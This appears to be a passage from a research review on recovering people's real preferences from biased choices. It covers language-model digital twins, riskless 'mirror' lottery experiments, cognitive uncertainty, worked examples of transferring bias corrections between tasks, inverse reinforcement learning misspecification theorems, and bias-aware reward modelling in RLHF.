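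The twins' accuracy was 71.7 per cent, with partial credit for near misses on a scale. When the participants repeated the questions about two weeks or more later, their new answers matched their old ones with 81.7 per cent accuracy. Toubia and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and report that the twins were 88 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. But random guessing scored 59.2 per cent. The twins beat guessing by 12.5 percentage points and the participants' repeated answers beat it by 22.5, so the twins' improvement over guessing was only about 56 per cent as large.

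Many of the twins' failures came from being too rational. Every twin used the best strategy for predicting a random sequence, compared with about 30 per cent of people. Another task described a flu that kills 10 per cent of patients and a vaccine against it that kills 5 per cent of those who take it. About 45 per cent of people refused the vaccine, but only 4 per cent of twins did. In a test of the sunk cost effect, the twins showed the opposite of the human bias. An observer relying on these twins would have missed some of the errors it most needed to know about.

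In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from sharing news articles to applying for jobs. This time the digital twins had all of each person's earlier answers, including those on biases. For each outcome, the researchers correlated the twins' answers with the participants' own.

| Information given to the language model | Average correlation with people's answers | Average accuracy (%) |
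|---|---:|---:|
| All earlier answers | 0.20 | 74.8 |
| Demographics only | 0.15 | 74.6 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.08 | 73.4 |
| No model, random answers | 0.00 | 62.9 |

More than 500 answers about a person raised the correlation only slightly above that from 14 demographic facts and hardly improved accuracy. An earlier study of twins based on two-hour interviews reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across the questions each person answered. A twin can do well on that measure just by giving popular answers. Peng and colleagues' correlations depend on telling people apart, which is also necessary for correcting an individual's choices.

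Even when twins' answers differ between people in the right way, they may all be too high or too low. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins based on all of each person's earlier answers might answer 3 and 5. The second pair of answers puts the people in the right order, but each is still one point too high.

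The researchers tried other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best version reached a correlation of only 0.23. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT, perhaps because Centaur is based on an older model or because of the format of the questions. More capable models may do better, but their greater knowledge could also make it harder for them to imitate someone who lacks it.

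Language models are also hard to test because they were trained on text about famous biases. People often stick with whichever option is preselected. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a well-known version of the experiment but not in a new one, so they may have been repeating the published result instead of predicting what the person would do.

*Synthetic Personalities* sets a lower standard, that a twin's behaviour should be plausible for a similar person and match people's behaviour in aggregate. That may be enough for market research, but an observer that met it could still correct the choices of the wrong people.

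### The same formula with different settings

Andrews and colleagues also compared each model's transfer error with its error when fitted to the target domain. The formula is the same in both cases, so only the settings account for the difference. At the 95th percentile, using settings from another domain multiplied the error by 1.30 for expected utility and by 1.82 for prospect theory with all four settings adjustable. When only γ was adjustable, the multiple was 1.47. A more detailed model of error can therefore lose more accuracy when its settings come from another domain.

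Thomas and colleagues' adjustment suggests that keeping the general pattern of choices and re-estimating only a few numbers for the new setting could limit this loss. Those numbers would still describe a group, whereas the digital twins were meant to predict individuals. The twins' weak correlations suggest that even a long record of someone's answers elsewhere is a poor substitute for measuring that person on the new task.

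Re-estimating the settings runs into the original problem, however, when the goal of the task is unknown. Thomas and colleagues could recognise the online workers' choices as noisy because they knew what each gamble paid and how students had chosen. But if 76 per cent of patients choose one treatment over another, they may prefer it only mildly, or they may prefer it strongly and be choosing as carelessly as the online workers.

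## Experiments on whether errors come from the difficulty of the problem

Some economists argue that many biases are responses to difficulty. When people can't easily work out which option is best, they fall back on shortcuts, which may lead to similar errors in choices about money, work and medicine. Errors then depend as much on the task as on the person, and an observer may be able to tell how hard a patient's choice is without knowing what the patient wants. Unlike the idea that people construct their preferences on the spot, this view allows that someone may have a settled preference and still fail to find the option that serves it.

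### Lotteries without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this view by removing the risk from lotteries while leaving their descriptions almost unchanged. In one task, participants saw 100 boxes, 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the payment was the contents of one box, chosen at random by a computer. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the payment was the total in all the boxes divided by 100, or $22.50 for certain. Participants valued each version by choosing between it and each of a series of sure sums that rose in steps of $1.

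Someone who dislikes risk has a good reason to value the lottery at less than $22.50, but valuing the mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake. On average, the 184 people in the main experiment valued both versions too low. When only 10 of the boxes contained $25, they valued both above the correct $2.50. With losses in place of gains, the errors reversed. Economists call this the fourfold pattern and usually attribute it to people giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Mirrors involve no probabilities, yet the pattern was about 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

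Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, also appeared without risk. Suppose 50 boxes contain $12 each and the other 50 each take away $10. The mirror then pays $1 for certain, but on average people wanted more than $12 in the gain boxes before they would choose the mirror over nothing. Loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

People who showed these patterns more strongly in mirrors also tended to show them more strongly in lotteries. The correlation across participants was 0.62, far higher than the correlations between behavioural tasks in the Basel-Berlin study. But the two versions used the same boxes, sums and price lists, so the errors carried over between two forms of one problem, not between areas of life.

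A mirror is close to an ideal source task because the observer knows the goal, and the target task differs from the mirror only in its risk. Suppose someone values the 90-box mirror at $19 and the lottery at $18. An observer who assumed the same error in both would attribute $3.50 of the lottery's $4.50 shortfall to error and only $1 to a dislike of risk.

If difficulty causes these errors, the arithmetic is not the main problem. When Oprea used four boxes instead of 100, the results hardly changed. Oprea suggests that people are avoiding the effort of thinking the problem through at all. Using a different method to collect valuations changed them about four times as much as removing the risk did. Among 113 students playing for five times the usual stakes, the fourfold pattern was smaller in both versions, and 82 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. The size of an error measured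 with one format and one set of stakes may therefore not hold for another.

### Difficulty or confusion?

Mirrors are unfamiliar, and some participants may have mistaken them for lotteries. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and concluded that a confusing design had produced the result. Participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about how lotteries paid and four about how mirrors paid, and three-quarters got at least one wrong. Among the remaining quarter, the median valuations of mirrors were correct, but those of lotteries still showed the fourfold pattern.

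Simonsohn, writing on the blog Data Colada, adds that 21 per cent of participants, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 more highly than a 90 per cent chance. Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern because sums picked at random between $0 and $25 average $12.50, which is too high for the 10 per cent chance and too low for the 90 per cent chance. People who are careless with both lotteries and mirrors will show the pattern in both, which could explain the correlation between them.

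Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the median doesn't reflect errors made by a minority of participants. Among the same error-free participants, on every task that tested for the fourfold pattern or loss aversion, average valuations of mirrors still departed from the correct sums in the direction of those patterns. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors was also about as strong as before. Oprea also argued that the questions were meant to teach people how mirrors worked. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and errors that might reflect confusion between mirrors and lotteries fell by more than half as they went through the mirror questions.

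These reanalyses are compatible. Among people who answered every question correctly, the typical person valued mirrors correctly, and those who misvalued them mostly erred in the same direction. An observer who used mirrors to correct that typical person's lottery choices would therefore change nothing, and the person's fourfold pattern would still need an explanation, perhaps a real attitude to risk.

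Both sides accept that some people's answers drift towards the middle of the scale. Simonsohn calls this measurement error, while Oprea considers it the kind of shortcut that mirrors were meant to detect. If a confusing experiment produced these answers, they are a poor guide to how the same people choose insurance, but if the difficulty of the problem produced them, similar errors should appear wherever options are hard to compare.

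Choices between two options avoid the problem of the scale, because random answers no longer look like the fourfold pattern, but the evidence from them conflicts. Oprea cites a follow-up experiment in which people made almost the same choices with lotteries as with mirrors. Simonsohn cites one by George Wu, a co-author of the criticism, in which people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when choosing between lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

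In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind with 999 people. A risky task might offer $16 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $30. The matching riskless task offered $16 or a sum written as a formula, 0.5 × $30. The researchers balanced the tasks so that someone who cared only about the average payout would choose the plain sum, here $16, half the time. When participants simply made their choices, they chose the plain sum in 76 per cent of the risky tasks and 64 per cent of the riskless ones. They chose the smaller amount in 24 per cent of all riskless tasks.

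Other participants had to write down what each option paid before choosing. Their errors in the riskless tasks fell to 11 per cent, but they still took the sure sum 74 per cent of the time in the risky tasks. Writing down the payments may have made the riskless problem easier as well as clearer, so this result alone does not show whether the errors came from difficulty or confusion. But the riskless pattern also weakened sharply when the researchers reminded people that the task involved no risk, even though the reminder did not make the arithmetic easier. Confusion therefore probably explains much of the resemblance between people's choices in lotteries and in the riskless versions.

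The link within individuals was also weak. Choosing correctly in a riskless task had a correlation of 0.15 with choosing the option with the higher average payout in the matching risky task. However, a single pair of choices is a much noisier measure than Oprea's averages over many tasks.

### Uncertainty and weaker responses

There is also evidence for difficulty beyond the mirror experiments. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) looked for the effects of difficulty in 30 main experiments on decisions such as how much to save, how hard to work, whether to cooperate and how to forecast a price. Including a few follow-ups, the experiments involved about 8,200 people and 89,000 decisions. In each one, the researchers varied one important feature of the problem, usually over 11 rounds, and measured how strongly people responded. In the work experiment, for example,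 they varied the pay per task.

After each decision, participants rated from 0 to 100 per cent how certain they were that it was their best one, given their preferences. For example, someone who had agreed to do 10 tasks rated their certainty that doing between 9 and 11 was their best decision. The researchers subtract this rating from 100 per cent and call the result cognitive uncertainty.

In 28 of the 30 experiments, people responded less to the feature when they were more uncertain, and 24 of these results were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. On average, responses were 33 per cent weaker when people were 50 per cent uncertain than when they were fully certain. With this average reduction, a pay rise that led fully certain people to do 10 more tasks would lead people who were 50 per cent uncertain to do only about 7 more.

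Enke and colleagues explain this with a simple model:

average decision = λ · (best decision) + (1 − λ) · (default)

The default is what the person would do before considering the details. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the problem becomes harder for them. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the Alcoa study.) Suppose someone's best decision is to do 4 tasks at low pay and 12 at high pay, their default is 8, and λ is 0.5. They will do 6 tasks at low pay and 10 at high pay. An observer who assumed no error would conclude that this person cares less about pay than they do.

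In eight of the experiments the researchers knew the right answer, and in all eight people responded too weakly. Cognitive uncertainty correlated at 0.31 with the size of the mistake in individual decisions, and at 0.68 when the researchers compared different versions of each problem. Uncertainty therefore predicted which problems people got wrong better than it predicted the error in any one decision. Multiplying the payments by ten in five of the experiments made little difference.

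Enke and Graeber (2019), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, had already used this kind of explanation for the fourfold pattern, base-rate neglect and errors in economic forecasts. This explanation accounts for why people respond too weakly to things that matter, but not why they respond to things that shouldn't matter, as in framing effects.

Bernheim and colleagues question what the certainty ratings measure. They asked people why they were not fully confident. For half of the risky choices, the most important reason was that people couldn't know what their chosen option would pay. Reasons that suggested a possible mistake, such as relying on a shortcut, were the most important for only 22 per cent of risky choices, compared with 52 per cent of riskless ones. The same rating could therefore mean different things in different domains.

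In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question. In about three-quarters of the cases where not knowing the payment was the main reason, people said it made them unsure which choice was best. This supports treating the ratings as a measure of difficulty. But Enke and Graeber agree that uncertainty is not a general way to detect mistakes. Its correlation with bias varies widely between tasks and is sometimes negative, because some people are confident but wrong.

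### One formula, measured again for each problem

If difficulty is the main cause of error, an observer could use the same formula for savings, work and medical treatment, but would need a new λ and a new default for each. In the work example, an observer who had learned a λ of 0.8 on an easier problem would infer that the best decisions are 5.5 and 10.5 tasks, when they are actually 4 and 12.

A person's average uncertainty is a poor substitute for these measurements. When Enke and colleagues used only that average, the 33 per cent reduction in responses shrank to 8.8 per cent. That figure may be too low, since people may use the rating scale differently, but most of the effect seems to come from changes in the same person's uncertainty between decisions. More able people presumably find more problems easy, which would fit the evidence that ability affects how often people err, but they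 can still find some problems hard.

The observer might be able to measure difficulty without knowing the person's goal, either by asking how certain the person is or by looking at the problem itself. Enke and Graeber examined 948 choices between a lottery and a sure payment, each of which people had faced five times. People contradicted themselves more often when the lottery's possible payments were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.53 across problems. But neither method identifies the default, and an observer who assumed the wrong default would shift every inferred preference in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount.

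An experimenter can distinguish difficulty from a stable personal bias by making a problem easier while keeping the person and the type of decision the same. The error should shrink if difficulty caused it and persist if it reflects a stable bias. Some of the evidence favours difficulty. Before collecting data, Enke and colleagues listed values that should make each problem easy, such as pay of zero. Listing them in advance matters because a researcher could otherwise call any problem hard after seeing people get it wrong. People were more certain near almost all of these values, and they generally responded more strongly where they were more certain.

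Someone who tends to work too little should do so at every rate of pay, while someone who drifts towards a default should work too much when pay is low and too little when it is high. In 26 of the 30 experiments, the more uncertain decisions followed the second pattern when compared with the more certain ones.

But nobody took part in more than one of these experiments, so the results do not show whether a person who responds too weakly to pay also responds too weakly to interest rates. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people problems with known answers in several domains and measure how hard each person found each problem. If difficulty explains the errors, a person's errors in one domain should add little to predictions of their errors in another, once those predictions account for how hard the person finds the new problem. If people have stable biases, some should consistently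 err more than others in the same direction across domains, even on problems they all find equally hard.

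## Worked example of a correction carried from one task to another

An observer who corrects a choice for an error measured on another task can end up further from the truth than one who makes no correction. How often this happens depends on how closely the errors on the two tasks are related.

### One person and one discount rate

Suppose a doctor offers someone with a painful knee a treatment that will help in 30 days, and the patient considers this benefit exactly as good as 40 units of comfort now. The observer wants to know what the benefit would be worth without the delay, and treats all of the patient's discounting as an error. Under the hyperbolic formula, the answer is:

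worth = 40 × (1 + 30k)

The observer has never measured this patient's discount rate for health, but the patient's rate in a money task was k = 0.01 per day. Using that rate, the observer infers that the benefit is worth 52. The table compares this estimate with the benefit's actual value at different discount rates for health.

| True k for health | True worth | Error using the money rate | Error with no correction |
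|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.002 | 42.4 | 9.6 too high | 2.4 too low |
| 0.005 | 46 | 6 too high | 6 too low |
| 0.01 | 52 | 0 | 12 too low |
| 0.03 | 76 | 24 too low | 36 too low |
| 0.05 | 100 | 48 too low | 60 too low |

If the observer corrects with the money rate, the error is 1,200 times the difference between the patient's money and health rates. With no correction, it is 1,200 times the health rate. The correction therefore helps only if the health rate is more than half the money rate. If the true health rate k is 0.002, the observer would have done better to leave the figure at 40.

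These errors could change the observer's advice. If the treatment also causes 60 units of discomfort now, an observer who values the benefit at 52 would advise against it, even though the benefit is worth 100 to a patient with a k of 0.05. If it causes 45 units, the observer would recommend it to a patient with a k of 0.002, who would be right to refuse because the benefit is worth only 42.4 to them. The errors grow with longer delays. If the benefit took a year to arrive, the observer would value it at 186, but its true value would be 770 for the first patient and 69 for the second.

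In the studies that Odum's team reviewed, discount rates for other outcomes were about three times as high as those for money. For a patient with that ratio, the benefit is worth 76, and the money rate gives only a third of the correction needed. If the observer tripled everyone's money rate, the result would be exactly right for this patient. But it would also be 76 for the patient whose benefit is worth 42.4, a much larger error than before.

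### Many people with different biases

To find the correction that works best on average, suppose the observer has to correct many people's choices. Each person's bias shifts their choice by s on the source task and by t on the target task. Across people, s and t both have mean m and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r.

The observer subtracts a guess, g, from each choice, so the inferred preference is wrong by t − g. Averaging the square of this error over everyone gives the mean squared error, which penalises large mistakes more than small ones. The observer has four obvious options:

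- Assume no bias, so g = 0. The error is the average of t², which is m² + 1.
- Carry over the person's own value, so g = s. The error is the variance of t − s, which is 1 + 1 − 2r, or 2(1 − r).
- Use the average bias on the target task, so g = m. The error is the variance of t, which is 1.
- Blend the two, so g = m + w(s − m), where w is the weight on the person's own value. The error is 1 − 2wr + w². This is smallest when w equals r, and it is then 1 − r².

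The person's own value works better than the average only when 2(1 − r) is less than 1, that is, when r is above 0.5. Below that, the observer would do better to use the average for everyone.

Carrying over the person's own value is more accurate than making no correction when r is above (1 − m²)/2. If the average bias is as large as the standard deviation of the biases, any positive correlation is enough. If the biases average zero, r must again be above 0.5.

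The table gives the errors for several correlations. In the last column, I assume that biases follow a bell curve.

| Correlation (r) | Own value | Target-task average | Best blend | People whose own value is the better guess (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.17, all measures of risk taking | 1.66 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 40 |
| 0.35, money and other outcomes in discounting | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 45 |
| 0.41, self-descriptions of risk taking | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 47 |
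| 0.50, the threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 50 |
| 0.85, one general factor retested after six months (not a cross-domain figure) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 69 |

The figures 0.17 and 0.41 come from the collection by Bagaïni and colleagues, and 0.85 comes from the Basel-Berlin study. All three describe attitudes to risk or delay, which may not be errors, so the table only illustrates the effect that correlations of this size would have.

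When r is 0.17, carrying over each person's own value from the source task gives a mean squared error two-thirds higher than using the average. The blend avoids this by giving the person's own value little weight. If the average bias is 1 and someone scored 2.5 on the source task, the blended estimate is 1.26 when r is 0.17 and 1.62 when r is 0.41.

The blend is never worse than the average, but at low correlations it is hardly better. The square root of the mean squared error gives a typical error in the original units. Using the blend instead of the average reduces this error by 1.5 per cent at a correlation of 0.17 and by 9 per cent at 0.41. Halving it would require a correlation of about 0.87, slightly higher than even the retest correlation.

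Statisticians face the same choice in clinical trials. They can compare patients' final scores, compare each patient's change from a score taken before treatment, or adjust the final scores using the correlation, r, between the two sets of scores. Senn, König and Posch (2026), in *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance*, explain that in large samples the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated treatment effect by 1 − r², so it never does worse than using the final scores alone. In small trials, estimating the correlation reduces precision somewhat, so the simpler methods may be better when the correlation is very low or very high.

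To estimate r and the average bias on the target task, an observer needs data from people whose goals on that task are known, including some who have also done the source task. In the knee example, somebody must have tested other patients on health decisions, even if nobody has tested the patient with the painful knee.

### Noise and unequal averages

The observed correlation applies when the observer has a single score from the source task and wants to correct a single choice on the target task, because random error in both limits how well one can predict the other. If the person has repeated the source task until random error averages out, and the observer wants to remove only the lasting bias from that person's choices on the target task, the noise-corrected correlation applies.

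Correcting for noise can reverse the result. Self-descriptions of risk taking have a reliability of 0.61, so the correction raises their correlation from 0.41 to 0.67. The error from carrying over a person's own value then falls from 1.18 to 0.66, below the error from using the average.

Many observers would be somewhere in between, with one noisy score from the source task and a lasting bias to remove on the target task. If the lasting biases have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r, the error from carrying over the raw score is:

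error = 1 + 1/reliability − 2r

For self-descriptions, this is 1.30. The raw score beats the average only if r is above 1/(2 × reliability), or 0.82 in this case. Behavioural measures of risk taking have a reliability of only 0.25, so r would have to be above 2, which is impossible. A single raw score from such a test is therefore worse than the average even if each person has exactly the same bias on both tasks. Giving the score less weight solves this, but then the observer learns little about the individual.

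The example so far assumes that the average bias is the same on both tasks. If the averages differ by d standard deviations, carrying over a person's own value adds d² to the error, which becomes d² + 2(1 − r). The errors from the target-task average and the blend stay the same, because both use the correct average. A person's own value then beats the average only if r is above 0.5 + d²/2. When the averages differ by half a standard deviation, r must be above 0.625. When they differ by a full standard deviation, even a perfect correlation gives no advantage.

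If the only average the observer knows is the source task's, using it for everyone gives an error of d² + 1. A person's own source-task value is a better guess whenever r is above 0.5, but both guesses include the same d² error from the difference between the tasks' averages. Unequal spreads also matter. If biases have a standard deviation of 2 on the source task and 1 on the target task, carrying over a person's own value cannot beat the target-task average at any correlation.

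### What a known bias can reveal

A bias can also help an observer who understands it, although these calculations treat it as something to subtract. Chan and colleagues proved that in some decision problems a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about their reward function, while a person with a suitable error reveals it completely. Ordinary random noise can be enough. A person who prefers tea to coffee and always chooses the better option takes tea every time, however strong the preference is. If they follow the Boltzmann model instead, they take tea more often the more they prefer it, so an observer who knows their beta can work out the strength of the preference.

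In their driving simulation, the driver had one of four possible reward functions, so an observer with no evidence would give the true one a probability of 25 per cent. An observer with the correct model typically gave it about 50 per cent after watching a driver who planned only three steps ahead, but still about 25 per cent after watching one who planned seven steps ahead.

The observer's model can help even if its form is slightly wrong. Chan and colleagues simulated some people who ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps and others who gave gradually less weight to later rewards. An observer who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for the other still did better than one who assumed random noise, though the tests used small artificial problems.

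### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, worked out which mistakes in the observer's model can be tolerated. In their analysis, the observer has unlimited data and finds a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who assumes the wrong beta will still infer a reward function that ranks every possible policy in the right order, as long as the person follows the Boltzmann model. In the example of the late-starting student, the assumed beta changed the size of the inferred advantage but not which start the observer thought was better. No other departure from the Boltzmann model preserves the whole ranking in every case.

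An observer who only needs to identify the best policies can use the Boltzmann model even when the person departs further from it. The person must still take every available action at least occasionally and take the best action most often in every situation, but they may be much more careless on hard problems than on easy ones. The guarantee fails if a bias makes a worse action the most common one, as when the student usually starts late but would be better off starting early. An observer who assumes that people never make mistakes has no guarantee if the person makes any.

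The same paper shows that an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor (γ, the number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay) cannot be sure of finding the best policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even the smallest error in γ removes the guarantee of a roughly correct reward function, although Skalse and Abate had expected a small error to do little harm.

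The theorem measures the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 means the rankings are nearly unrelated. If the observer's γ differs at all from the person's, the difference between the reward function the observer infers and the person's actual one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The theorem applies if the person's actions affect what happens next, any reward function is possible, and the observer uses one of the standard models of behaviour. A similar theorem covers wrong assumptions about how actions lead to outcomes.

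This is because an observer can often move reward from one time to another without changing the predicted behaviour. Suppose a patient can accept a treatment and receive one reward this month and another next month, or decline it and receive 0. If the observer assumes a γ of 0.90, the two reward functions in the table fit the patient's behaviour equally well.

| | Reward this month | Reward next month | Total if γ is 0.90 | Total if γ is 0.91 |
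|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First reward function | −8 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Second reward function | 172 | −190 | 1.0 | −0.9 |

If the patient's real γ is 0.91, accepting the treatment is the better choice under the first reward function and the worse one under the second. Watching more patients with the same wants make this choice would not help the observer decide between the two functions.

The second function describes a wonderful month followed by a terrible one, and an observer who knew anything about the treatment would reject it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so one such counterexample removes the guarantee. They also acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions in advance might restore it. In the knee example, a wrong discount rate caused only a proportional error because the observer had to infer a single reward at a known time.

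### When small errors in the model stay small

Hong and colleagues also proved a theorem about people choosing from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any record of behaviour and any model the observer might use, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward function is more than half the largest possible. This holds even if every recorded action was the one the person was most likely to take.

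Such a person's behaviour would have to depart from the model at exactly the recorded actions and almost nowhere else, as if a driver had a habit of turning the wheel by 12.37 degrees but not by 12.36 or 12.38. Real biases are unlikely to match an observer's data so precisely.

Hong and colleagues' more encouraging theorem holds if exactly one reward function fits the data best and the probability of each action changes in a regular way as the reward changes. The second condition, called strong log-concavity, means roughly that if making chocolate more rewarding leads someone to prefer it to vanilla, making it more rewarding still will never lead them back to vanilla. When both conditions hold, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average difference between the model and the person's behaviour, so this limit falls in proportion as the model improves.

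They also calculated how much an error in γ can contribute to that difference:

difference ≤ 2 × actions × largest reward × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

Here γ₁ is the observer's discount factor and γ₂ is the person's. With four actions and a largest reward of 1, discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91 give a limit of about 8.9. Discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99 differ by the same amount but give a limit of 400. By comparison, if a model predicts an even split between two options and a person chooses one of them 73 per cent of the time, the difference on this measure is 0.11. The theorem therefore guarantees that the harm shrinks as the error in γ shrinks, but it allows much harm when people look far ahead.

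In the simulations, however, small differences between the model and the behaviour led to only small errors in the inferred reward. Simulated people on three small grids could stop at a nearby reward or continue past traps to a larger one. The result held both for those who gave too little weight to later rewards and for those who underestimated the chance of slipping off course. The observer had to infer only the size of the larger reward, so it could not move reward between different times.

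Skalse and Abate object that the first of Hong and colleagues' conditions fails in most real cases, because many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions, since two functions can be close and still rank policies in opposite orders. The two sets of theorems are consistent because Hong and colleagues assume that the observer can already exclude alternatives like the second reward function in the treatment example, while Skalse and Abate count them as possible errors. An observer who carries a discount rate from one task to another therefore needs good independent knowledge of which rewards are plausible on the target task.

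Both analyses of a wrong γ assume that people discount by the same proportion at each step, whereas the knee example used the hyperbolic formula. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied hyperbolic discounting in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They found that even when the observer's model is correct, a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour alone does not, in general, reveal enough about their reward function to identify the best policy.

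It may not even be clear which policy is best, because hyperbolic discounters can reverse their choices. In Skalse and Abate's example, someone buys a gym membership intending to exercise but, once they have it, prefers to go home. An observer who knew k and all the rewards exactly would still have to decide whether the original plan or the later choice reflected the person's interests.

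## Judging or testing for error case by case

An observer who can recognise errors one at a time may not need a general model of how a person errs. One recent method uses a language model to judge each choice for signs of bias. In another, the observer changes the results of a person's choices and watches how the person reacts.

### A separate beta for each comparison

Companies that train language models often ask people to compare two answers to the same question. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and the companies then train the language model to produce answers that score well. If people prefer an answer because of a bias, the language model learns the bias too.

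The reward model usually relies on the Boltzmann formula, with the same beta for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own:

β = logistic(k(θ − D)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a second language model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Beta is 0.5 when D equals the threshold θ, and k sets how steeply beta falls as D rises past it. (This k is unrelated to the discount rate.)

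Suppose three people out of four say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The judge gives a D of 0.5 to that answer and 0.3 to the correct one. With the paper's settings for the larger of its two data sets, a k of 30 and a θ of 0.40, beta is about 0.05 for each wrong choice and 0.95 for the correct one. If beta were 1 for all four people, the best-fitting reward model would score the wrong answer 1.1 higher than the correct one, and any other single positive beta would also put the wrong answer ahead. With the separate betas, the model scores the correct answer about 2.6 higher, even though only one person chose it.

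As with the student's late starts, a low beta gives an error less weight but doesn't correct its direction. If all four people had chosen the wrong answer, the reward model would still learn to score it higher, only more slowly, so the method needs some people to get the answer right.

### Results with simulated bias

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One has 205 questions covering 8 biases, and the other has about 30,000 cases covering 30 biases, of which they used 29. They reduced each question to a pair of answers, one correct and one reflecting the bias. They simulated biased labels for these pairs rather than collecting labels from people, usually preferring the biased answer three times as often as the correct one.

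Before this training, the language model correctly answered 42.4 per cent of the test questions in the larger set. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct with a beta of 1 throughout (%) | Correct with separate betas (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

At the three-to-one ratio, neither random betas nor fixed betas of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did better than a beta of 1. On the smaller set, separate betas gave 49.2 per cent correct, compared with 9 to 10 per cent for the alternatives. That was also 8.3 percentage points better than the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions, this improvement could be due to chance.

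These effects are large, but the design made them depend almost entirely on the judge. Every question had the same ratio of biased to correct labels, so the only clue in the labels to the right answer was that the majority was always wrong. The reward model could learn the right answers only by following the judge. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points on all 21 biases where the judge identified the biased answer over 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point on the four where the judge was right less than 55 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that a good judge can override bad labels, which is easier than working out what real people want.

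The fairly small language model that judged the larger set also needed some known answers, because it sometimes mistook the correct answer for the biased one. The researchers checked it on 20 examples of each bias and reversed its scores for any bias it consistently got backwards. With this correction, it identified the biased answer in 82.2 per cent of pairs. A much stronger model, which judged the smaller set, did so in 98 per cent of pairs without the correction.

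Another test is relevant to whether an observer could correct errors just by recognising difficult problems. Accuracy on the smaller set was 9.4 per cent when beta depended only on how likely a question was to provoke bias, and 54.6 per cent when it depended on the answer the person chose. Distrusting only the suspect answers can overturn the majority answer, which distrusting everyone who answers a hard question does not do.

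This method can work even if a person makes different errors in different domains, but the judge must be able to recognise an error from the question and the answer. That is feasible for the Linda problem because the rules of probability determine the correct answer. If a patient chooses a weaker treatment because it works sooner, the judge would have to decide whether impatience is a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. The restriction is sensible, but it excludes many of the choices for which an observer would most want help.

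### One beta for each type of feedback

Earlier work varied beta less finely. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fitted one beta to each type of feedback a person might give a robot: demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or stopping the robot partway along one. Demonstrating a route with awkward controls is harder than comparing two finished routes, so demonstrations should usually have a lower beta.

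The researchers fit beta by setting four reward functions on a grid of coloured tiles and collecting five responses for each. They then used that beta to infer an unknown reward function from five more responses of the same type. The source and target tasks therefore had different rewards but used the same kind of grid and feedback.

In simulations, fitting beta helped when the person was short-sighted, but not when the person was over-optimistic about good outcomes. The best-fitting beta was nearly the same across reward functions for a short-sighted person, but varied more for an optimistic one. When short-sightedness was extreme, the observer still could not identify the right reward function even though beta hardly varied, because many reward functions fitted the behaviour about equally well.

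Ghosal and colleagues also studied seven people, fitting each person's beta on four known reward functions and using it to infer a fifth. The fitted beta improved inferences from demonstrations, which slippery controls had made difficult. It made little difference to inferences from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

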